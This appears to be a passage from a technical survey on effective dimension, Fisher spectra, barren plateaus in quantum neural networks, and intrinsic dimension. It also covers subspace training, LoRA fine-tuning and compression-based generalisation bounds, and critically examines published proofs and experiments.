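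In 2018, McClean and colleagues showed that in sufficiently expressive circuits with random parameters, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem known as a barren plateau. *Qkabrine* (2026), which describes a method for choosing circuits, notes that more expressive circuits are more prone to this problem. Abbas and colleagues use effective dimension as a measure of expressive power, so this is a reason to be cautious about treating a high effective dimension as a sign of trainability.

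A very simple circuit shows how a plateau can arise. Start $S$ qubits at 0, rotate qubit $i$ by an angle $\theta_i$, and measure all of them. Score the result $+1$ if the number of ones is even and $-1$ if it is odd. The average score is

$$\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2\cdots\cos\theta_S.$$

The derivative with respect to any angle is a product of $S$ sines and cosines, so its variance over random angles is $2^{-S}$. With 20 qubits, a typical derivative is about 0.001, and reducing the measurement noise to the size of the derivative takes about a million runs. With 50 qubits, it takes about $10^{15}$ runs. If we measure only the first qubit, the average score is $\cos\theta_1$, and the variance of its derivative is 1/2 for any number of qubits.

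Measuring all the qubits together, as in the first case, is called a global measurement. Abbas and colleagues also used a global measurement, since their quantum models predict the class from whether the number of ones measured is even or odd.

### From small gradients to small eigenvalues

Abbas and colleagues argue that a barren plateau forces the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix towards zero. They conclude that a model whose eigenvalues are not concentrated near zero is unlikely to have a plateau.

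The proof in the 2020 preprint by Abbas and colleagues starts from the gradient of the training loss, which is the average of the gradients for the individual examples. On a plateau, the mean and variance of each entry of this average gradient over random parameters are at most some exponentially small number $\omega$. The preprint writes each entry of the Fisher matrix as the product of two entries of the average gradient. If that were right, each diagonal entry of the matrix would average at most $\omega+\omega^2$. The trace would then average at most $d(\omega+\omega^2)$, so every eigenvalue would be tiny.

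However, the Fisher matrix is the average of the gradients' outer products, which generally differs from the outer product of the average gradient. Suppose the same input appears twice in the training set with opposite labels, and the model gives each label probability 1/2. The two gradients are $g$ and $-g$, so the average gradient is zero, but the Fisher matrix is $gg^\top$. The preprint's formula also gives a matrix with at most one nonzero eigenvalue, which contradicts the even spectra the preprint reports for its quantum model. The journal version by Abbas and colleagues repeats the derivation unchanged in its supplement.

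Tiny Fisher eigenvalues imply a tiny loss gradient, as long as the predicted probabilities are not too close to zero, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Vanishing eigenvalues are therefore a warning sign, but larger ones don't rule out a plateau.

Thanasilp, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Subtleties in the trainability of quantum machine learning models*, proved a version of the original claim using the correct average. They assume that the model's output has a barren plateau for every training example, that the predicted probabilities don't get too close to zero, and that the number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the number of qubits. The entries of the Fisher matrix then shrink exponentially on average. If they don't shrink exponentially and the other assumptions hold, at least one example has no plateau.

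The loss could still have a plateau, because the gradients for different examples might cancel. If those gradients are unrelated, averaging over $n$ examples reduces the variance only by a factor of $n$, which is far from exponential. The conclusion of Abbas and colleagues is therefore plausible in ordinary cases, but their proof doesn't establish it. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) makes a more modest claim for the same kind of test, that the absence of a plateau signature is necessary but not sufficient for trainability.

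### How far a few qubits can show

Whether a model has a barren plateau depends on how it behaves as the number of qubits grows, but Abbas and colleagues measured spectra for only 4 to 10 qubits. Over that range, the spectrum of their main quantum model stayed roughly the same, while the eigenvalues of a version with a simpler data encoding became more concentrated near zero. They concluded that the main model's harder encoding makes it more resistant to plateaus.

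Thanaslip and colleagues found the opposite in related circuits. Their circuits used an encoding from the same source as the harder one above, then a single layer of rotations and a global measurement. All the eigenvalues shrank exponentially, for both MNIST images and random data. The researchers also argue that no practical encoding can remove a plateau caused by a global measurement, and found that encodings that strongly entangle the qubits can create plateaus even with local measurements.

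The two teams' results may disagree partly because they used different trainable circuits, and partly because Abbas and colleagues drew every angle from between $-1$ and 1 radian instead of from the full circle. In the product of cosines above, going from 4 to 10 qubits reduces the variance of the gradient 64-fold with angles from the full circle, but only about sevenfold with the narrower range. The decline with the narrower range is still exponential, but it is much harder to see with so few qubits.

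### What the normalisation hides

On a barren plateau, even the largest eigenvalues vanish, while a typical classical network has a few large eigenvalues and most near zero. Telling the two apart requires knowing the overall size of the eigenvalues, which the trace normalisation removes from the Fisher effective dimension.

Shrinking every Fisher eigenvalue a millionfold would be harmless with exact gradients and a quadratic loss, since we could make the steps a million times larger. On a quantum computer, larger steps would also amplify the measurement noise, so we would need to run the circuit far more times to find the right direction. Two circuits can therefore have the same effective dimension even if only one is practical to train.

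Measuring the effective dimension on a quantum computer would not avoid the problem. Thanasilp and colleagues point out that on a plateau, estimating the normalised Fisher matrix takes exponentially many runs, because we must measure its tiny entries before rescaling them. The natural gradient method has the same difficulty.

Gujju, Harang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use the local effective dimension to measure trainability in *QuProFS*, which searches for good quantum circuits without training them and also measures other properties. The unnormalised spectrum is better for detecting plateaus, and *Hybrid Fourier Neural Operator for Surrogate Modeling of Laser Processing* (2026) inspects the Fisher eigenvalues directly for this purpose. Using the trace alone would be simpler still. In Thanaslip and colleagues' experiments, the trace fell exponentially together with the gradient's variance.

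### When bad local minima disappear

Training can also fail if the optimiser gets stuck in a local minimum with high loss. *Theory of overparametrization in quantum neural networks* (Larocca, Ju and colleagues, 2021) connects this problem to the rank of the quantum Fisher matrix. This matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the circuit's quantum state before measurement. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the parameters can move the state.

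Adding parameters increases the rank until it reaches a maximum. Larocca and colleagues call a circuit overparametrised once this happens for every training input. With fewer parameters, the circuit can reach only a small part of the space of available states, and a point may be a local minimum only because every direction that lowers the loss leads to states the circuit can't reach. Adding parameters makes these directions available, so the optimiser can escape.

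Larocca and colleagues proved that the rank can't exceed the dimension of the circuit's dynamical Lie algebra, which contains all the directions in which its gates can move the state. These include directions that neither of two gates provides alone but that alternating between them can produce. The same limit applies to the effective dimension of Abbas and colleagues as the amount of data goes to infinity. Simulations by Larocca and colleagues support the claim that bad minima disappear when the rank saturates, but this has not been proved.

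In one simulation, they looked for the lowest energy of a chain of up to 10 interacting spins, starting from 50 random settings for each circuit. With few parameters, most runs failed. The success rate rose rapidly to almost 100% when the number of parameters was close to the dimension of the algebra, which is 100 for an open chain of 10 spins. In a similar simulation, *Theoretical Guarantees for Permutation-Equivariant Quantum Neural Networks* (2022) found that the success rate jumped just before the rank saturated.

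Once the rank of the quantum Fisher matrix saturates, each new parameter adds a zero eigenvalue. A 200-parameter circuit for the 10-spin chain has at least 100 zero eigenvalues. Yet Larocca and colleagues found that adding parameters beyond saturation could make training more reliable, up to a limit. This is hard to reconcile with treating a large share of near-zero eigenvalues as a sign of poor trainability.

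Reaching saturation isn't always practical. For the general-purpose circuits that many researchers use, the dimension of the algebra is $4^S$ for $S$ qubits, or about $10^{30}$ for 50 qubits. The rank can saturate earlier, as in a four-qubit example where it was 30 although the algebra had dimension 256. But 30 is the number of independent directions in which a four-qubit state can change, and that number roughly doubles with each additional qubit. Circuits with such large algebras can also have barren plateaus, so removing bad minima wouldn't be enough to make them trainable.

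*Effects of noise on the overparametrization of quantum neural networks* (García-Martín, Larocca and Cerezo, 2023) found that hardware noise can make zero eigenvalues of the quantum Fisher matrix positive. On a real device, the matrix's rank may therefore not show whether a circuit has enough parameters.

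## Experiments on effective dimension and training loss

Researchers can calculate the global effective dimension before training a network. If it predicted how low the training loss would get, they could use it to choose a network without training every candidate. For this purpose, Datres and colleagues want a measure that agrees with performance after training and takes less computation than training.

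### Eight-parameter models and two kinds of iris

In 2020, Abbas and colleagues compared three kinds of model: their main quantum network, a quantum network with a simpler data encoding, and fully connected classical networks. They first measured the effective dimension of models with 40 parameters, four inputs and two outputs. For the classical networks, they tried every layout of that size with several activation functions and reported the one whose Fisher matrix had the highest average rank. The main quantum network had the highest effective dimension for every amount of data they considered. The simpler quantum network came second and the classical network last.

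They then trained three models, each with eight parameters, to tell two species of iris apart from four measurements of each flower. They trained each model for 100 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated this 100 times. The main quantum network reached the lowest average loss and varied least between runs. But the classical network reached a lower average loss than the simpler quantum network despite having a lower effective dimension, although its results varied much more.

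The evidence would be limited even if the training losses of all three models had followed the expected order. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to the loss would match the correct ranking one time in six by chance.

Having only eight parameters also severely restricts the design of a classical network. With four inputs and two outputs, only two fully connected layouts have exactly eight weights, and neither has bias terms. One has no hidden layer, and the other has three hidden layers of one unit each. Both classify using a single weighted sum of the four measurements. In the deeper layout, a single ReLU unit stuck at zero would stop training completely, so its results could vary widely.

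The main quantum network has a fixed encoding that multiplies pairs of measurements. These products don't count as parameters, but they give the network non-linear features that the classical network lacks. The quantum network's faster training could come from these features rather than from its Fisher spectrum.

The experiment provides even less evidence about large classical networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. Their extra parameters add many zero eigenvalues, which don't necessarily slow training.

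Abbas and colleagues also trained the main quantum network once on a real quantum computer, a 27-qubit IBM device. They simplified the circuit to suit the hardware by removing some of the links between qubits. The loss levelled off after about 33 steps, below the average loss in the simulations. With only one run, we can't tell whether the lower loss came from the device, the simpler circuit or a lucky starting point.

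### Comparing classical networks of similar size

Datres and colleagues compared classical networks with one another, which avoids the differences between quantum and classical models. One of their datasets was Covertype, where the task is to use 54 features of a patch of land to predict which of seven types of forest covers it. A typical network for this task had 16 hidden units and 976 weights. The networks they compared had roughly equal numbers of parameters, and they report that the two-scale measure correlated well with training error.

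They calculated the eigenvalues exactly, using 100 examples and 100 random parameter settings. They also developed a version that needs less computation and works through the network one layer at a time. It was almost identical to the full measure in tests on a Covertype network and a small convolutional network for MNIST.

However, their Fisher matrix measures something slightly different from the one in earlier sections. An ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input, so they made it probabilistic by adding a little random noise to every layer's output. They then treated the outputs of all layers, including hidden ones, as the model's predictions. A weight therefore counts if it changes a hidden unit, even if that unit doesn't affect the final prediction.

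The ranking of networks can also depend on the amount of data. With $\zeta=0$, as in these experiments, and a constant Fisher matrix with normalised eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$, the two-scale measure is

$$\frac{\sum_i\log\left(1+\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i}/s\right)}{\log(1/s)},$$

where $s$ is the box size, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. The table compares the four-parameter model from earlier with a second model that has three equal eigenvalues and one eigenvalue of zero.

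| Eigenvalues | $s=0.1$ | $s=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 0.36, 0.036, 0.004 | 2.82 | 3.38 |
| 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 0 | 3.30 | 3.06 |

The second model has the higher effective dimension with large boxes and the lower one with small boxes. Training loss may also change with the amount of data, but there is no reason to expect the models' order by loss to switch at the same point. Anyone using effective dimension to choose a network would need to fix the box size in advance, since otherwise they could pick the size that happens to match the losses.

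### Predicting cloud cover

Pastori, Grundner and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Neural Networks for Cloud Cover Parameterizations in Climate Models*, repeated the quantum comparison on a practical problem. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells often tens of kilometres wide, so they can't represent individual clouds and instead use a rule to estimate how much of each cell is cloudy. The team trained small networks on data from a much more detailed simulation to predict this fraction from six quantities, including humidity, temperature and pressure.

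They compared two quantum networks, with 109 and 114 parameters, to a classical network with 119. The classical network performed best of six layouts, so it is a stronger baseline than the one in the iris experiment. For each network, they drew 200 random parameter settings, calculated the Fisher matrices, and then trained the network from those same settings on 100,000 examples.

The Fisher spectra agreed with the findings of Abbas and colleagues. Both quantum networks had more uniform eigenvalues and a higher effective dimension than the classical one, and their spectra varied less between settings. Despite these differences, all three networks converged at a similar speed to a similar loss, and the classical network's final loss was slightly lower.

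Pastori and colleagues also examined a larger group of models, including all six classical layouts and several other quantum designs. They found no clear correlation between effective dimension and how far the parameters moved during training, how much the loss varied between starting points, or how widely the final parameters were spread.

Measurement noise affected training much more than effective dimension did. The comparison above used simulations that calculated the quantum networks' outputs exactly, but a real device has to estimate them from repeated measurements. With about 10,000 measurements per estimate, training closely followed the exact simulation. With far fewer, the loss fell at first, but training became unstable once the gradients were as small as the noise. Adding a small penalty on the variance of the predictions made training stable with only 100 measurements. All these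 runs used the same circuits, so the exact effective dimensions did not change.

The study covers one task and circuits of at most eight qubits, so it doesn't test whether the spectrum can predict barren plateaus in larger circuits. But it shows that a clear difference in effective dimension doesn't always lead to a difference in training.

### Varying effective dimension and fit to the target

Pastori and colleagues suggested that the classical network did slightly better because its functions suited the cloud data. Three of the four researchers tested this idea in *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models*. They built models in which they could separately change the effective dimension and the fit to the target.

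Their models are sums of waves, a form that also describes many quantum networks. We can write the output as

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,e_k(x)\,c_k(\theta).$$

Each $e_k$ is a fixed function of the input, made of sines and cosines. Each $c_k$ is a function of the parameters, and the strength $s_k$ sets how much the parameters can change the amount of $e_k$ in the output. Training can only rescale $e_1$ if $s_1$ is the only strength above zero, but it can adjust the amounts of all $K$ functions if the strengths are equal.

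The effective dimension is highest when the strengths are equal and falls as they become more unequal. Their overall size has no effect, because the trace normalisation removes it. The rank of the Fisher matrix can't exceed $K$, however many parameters the model has.

The researchers call a model biased towards a target if some setting of its parameters reproduces the target exactly. This differs from the meaning of bias in statistics. An unbiased model has randomly chosen functions that are unrelated to the target, so it almost certainly can't match the target exactly.

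Each model had two versions. In the main experiment, the target used six of the 17 available functions. The full version gave all 17 the same strength. The cutoff version kept the first six at that strength and weakened the rest by factors of $e^{-1/\xi}$, $e^{-2/\xi}$ and so on. With $\xi=1$, the seventh function has 37% of its original strength and the seventeenth has less than 0.002%. One way to count the functions in use is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the squared strength of function $i$ divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. This count is 17 for the full version and about 6.3 for the cutoff version.

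The researchers trained both versions with Adam and recorded the lowest mean squared error that each reached. They repeated the experiment with many random models, and also with a larger problem:

| | Main experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Parameters | 7 | 24 |
| Available functions | 17 | 2,401, in 30 combinations |
| Training examples | 25 | 1,296 |
| Random starts per model | 30 | 7 |

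In both experiments, the cutoff version, which has the lower effective dimension, reached a lower training loss when the models were biased towards the target, but the full version usually did better when they were unbiased. The difference in loss grew with the difference in effective dimension, whether or not the models were biased. The paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs, so their direction is easier to compare with other work than their magnitude.

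The cutoff version also kept its advantage when the researchers perturbed the target so that the biased models could only approximate it. This held over a range of perturbations, but as the match became worse, the full version gained the advantage.

### What the controlled experiment explains

In the biased case, the cutoff removes only functions that aren't needed to fit the target. Removing functions that are needed would also lower the effective dimension, but it would make the fit worse. The biased models therefore benefit from the removal of irrelevant functions, and the lower effective dimension is a side effect.

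The unbiased case partly tests what the models can represent. No parameter setting reproduces the target, so even a perfect optimiser would leave some error. The full version can combine more functions and usually gets closer to the target. That is an advantage if we define trainability by the final loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is easier to descend.

The researchers explain the biased case with a simplified model of training in which the Fisher eigenvalues stay fixed, so the squared error along a function with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-4\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time. Both versions have the same eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, for the functions in the target, but the cutoff version has a smaller eigenvalue, $\gamma\lambda_0$, for the irrelevant functions. Its initial squared error along the irrelevant functions is also smaller by the factor $\gamma$, because it can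 hardly produce them.

With $\gamma=0.1$, the cutoff version starts with a tenth of the irrelevant error but removes it at a tenth of the rate. The full version catches up at $t\approx0.64/\lambda_0$ and then has the lower loss. If every eigenvalue is above zero, the advantage of a low effective dimension is temporary in this simplified model.

The cutoff version's advantage can last if there are fewer parameters than functions. Seven parameters can change the output in at most seven independent ways at any one setting of their values, so at least ten of the 17 eigenvalues are zero. In the simplified model, the errors in those directions never shrink, and the cutoff version has less error there. This fits another of the paper's experiments, with 25 functions, where the cutoff version's advantage fell as the researchers added parameters, then levelled off at about 25 parameters. The advantage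 didn't disappear, so the simplified model can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also suggest that the full version gets stuck in local minima more often.

These experiments cover only regression with Fourier models and artificial targets. They measure training loss and leave tests of generalisation and of ordinary neural networks to future work.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on these details. Suppose that model A can represent a function that model B can't approximate, and B can represent another that A can't approximate. Each model can then reach a lower loss than the other when its own function is the target. The global effective dimension doesn't use the labels, so it is the same for both targets and can't correctly predict which model can reach the lower loss in both cases.

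Effective dimension is still commonly used in quantum machine learning. The Fourier paper lists several studies from 2026 that use it to compare or design models, including one on electrical power networks and one on a photonic quantum computer. The 2026 paper on laser processing, *Hybrid Fourier Neural Operator*, uses the Fisher eigenvalues themselves as evidence that its circuit is trainable. Vanishing eigenvalues can be a sign of barren plateaus, but the evidence above gives little reason to expect a circuit with higher effective dimension to train better than another of the same size.

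### Training in a random subspace

Another way to find out how many directions matter is to train in only a few of them. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, started from random weights $\theta_0$ and restricted training to

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pu,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $k$ columns. Training adjusts only the $k$ numbers in $u$, although each of them moves many or all of the network's weights. Li and colleagues increased $k$ until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called that value the intrinsic dimension.

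*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* illustrates intrinsic dimension with a model that has 1,000 parameters. The loss is zero if the first 100 parameters add up to 1, the next 100 add up to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 directions free. A random subspace with ten dimensions almost always contains a perfect solution, because it gives ten equations in ten unknowns, while one with nine dimensions almost never does.

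Real tasks needed more dimensions, but usually far fewer than the network's parameter count:

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 1,055,610 | 9,000 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

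The intrinsic dimension varies much less with network size than the parameter count does. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of parameters varied about 24-fold and the intrinsic dimension by only about a third. The intrinsic dimension also depends strongly on the labels. A larger fully connected network needed about 190,000 dimensions to memorise random labels for 50,000 MNIST images, or 3.8 per label.

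These figures depend on the 90% threshold, which is low for MNIST. A linear classifier, with no hidden layers, gets about 92% of the digits right. For real labels, Li and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out images, so their intrinsic dimension reflects generalisation as well as training.

In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) set a target training loss or accuracy and recorded how often networks reached it when trained in random subspaces of different dimensions. The success rate rose sharply from nearly zero to nearly one around a threshold dimension. A stricter target raised this threshold. The threshold fell when a short period of ordinary training first lowered the starting loss.

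### How the threshold relates to a Fisher count

A quadratic loss shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, training starts at a distance $R$ from the minimum, and we want the loss to be within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. The parameter settings that meet this target form an ellipsoid that extends a distance $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$ from the minimum along eigenvector $i$. Training hardly needs to correct the error in directions where this distance is much greater than $R$, but each direction where it is much less than $R$ uses up about one dimension of the subspace.

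With many parameters, a random subspace is large enough if its dimension exceeds about

$$\sum_i\frac{R^2}{R^2+2\epsilon/\lambda_i}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z},\qquad z=\frac{2\epsilon}{R^2}.$$

This is MacKay's measure. For the four-parameter model with $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, $z$ is 0.1 and the sum is 2.06, although four parameters are too few for the approximation to be accurate. A lower target loss or a more distant starting point reduces $z$, so more directions count. Larsen and colleagues found the same tendencies in neural networks.

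Despite this link, the threshold for a neural network can differ greatly from a count of its Fisher eigenvalues. The Fisher matrix describes how sensitive the predictions are to the weights at a single setting of those weights, whereas subspace training depends on the whole region between the starting weights and a good solution. The Fisher matrix at the starting weights is also the same for real and random labels, so it can't explain why random labels require so many more dimensions.

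Intrinsic dimension also can't replace a training run, which Datres and colleagues hope their measure will do. To find the threshold, we have to train the network repeatedly in subspaces of different sizes, so we learn how hard the task was for that network only after training it.

It can also change when we rescale the layers. In the model $w_1w_2x+b$, setting $(w_1,w_2)$ to $(1,1)$ or $(10,0.1)$ gives the same predictions, but a random step of a given length from $(10,0.1)$ usually changes the product $w_1w_2$ much more than one from $(1,1)$. Its advantage over the normalised effective dimension is that adding useless parameters doesn't change the number of conditions training has to satisfy.

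Larsen and colleagues also built a subspace from the main directions in which the weights had moved during an ordinary training run, and found that it needed far fewer dimensions than a random subspace. The random threshold is therefore an upper limit on the number of directions that training needs when we know which ones to choose.

### Fine-tuning language models

Pretrained language models can learn a new task using few dimensions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from a model's pretrained weights instead of random ones. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, needed 207 dimensions to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for a larger dataset of paired questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed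 about 1,600 and 8,000 for the same two tasks.

These numbers also depend on a generous threshold, 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs in the first task mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes is right about 68% of the time. Full fine-tuning reaches about 91%, which puts the threshold at about 82%. The 207 dimensions therefore provide only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering yes.

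Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining continued and tended to be lower for larger models. This fits the quadratic example. Pretraining may bring the weights closer to good solutions for many tasks, which would reduce $R$ and therefore the number of dimensions required.

This work helped to motivate LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each selected weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, two thin matrices of width 4 contain 8,000 trainable numbers in total, compared with a million in the full matrix. LoRA's subspace isn't random, and users choose its size in advance, so the number of LoRA parameters doesn't measure the intrinsic dimension.

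More recent experiments have used even fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters by training just 13, and it solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems. The model could already solve most of them, so the training mainly had to bring out existing abilities. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and found that training on worked solutions took 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to reach the same performance. The number of dimensions a task needs therefore depends partly on the training signal.

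### From subspaces to compression bounds

Random subspaces can also be used to compress a network, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) did in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, the source of the CIFAR-10 bound that Wilson cites. A short random seed can recreate the starting weights and the matrix $P$, so we only need to store the seed and the numbers in $u$. Lotfi and colleagues rounded these numbers to a few shared values during training, then used shorter codes for the more common values.

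The bound described earlier uses the compressed size as the network's description length and adds a penalty for that length to the training error. In the earlier case of 50,000 training examples and no training errors, a 10,000-bit description gave a bound of about 26%. A network trained in a 5,000-dimensional subspace would have a description of about this length if each coordinate took two bits.

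A smaller subspace can give a better bound even if the network fits the data less well. With 1,000 dimensions, the description takes only 2,000 bits and the penalty falls to about 12 percentage points, so a training error of 10% gives a bound of about 22%. The tightest bound may therefore apply to a network that makes many errors on its training data, which helps explain why training error made up so much of these bounds in Zhang and Louis's analysis.

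For CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of about 58% without using any of the data to choose the prior. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced it to about 35%. The 16.6% bound Wilson cites comes from a third approach, which uses part of the CIFAR-10 training set to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. This is valid, but it resembles measuring the error on held-out data. The 58% bound is much looser, but it is better evidence that the network is simple, because everything the network learned from CIFAR-10 counts towards its description length.
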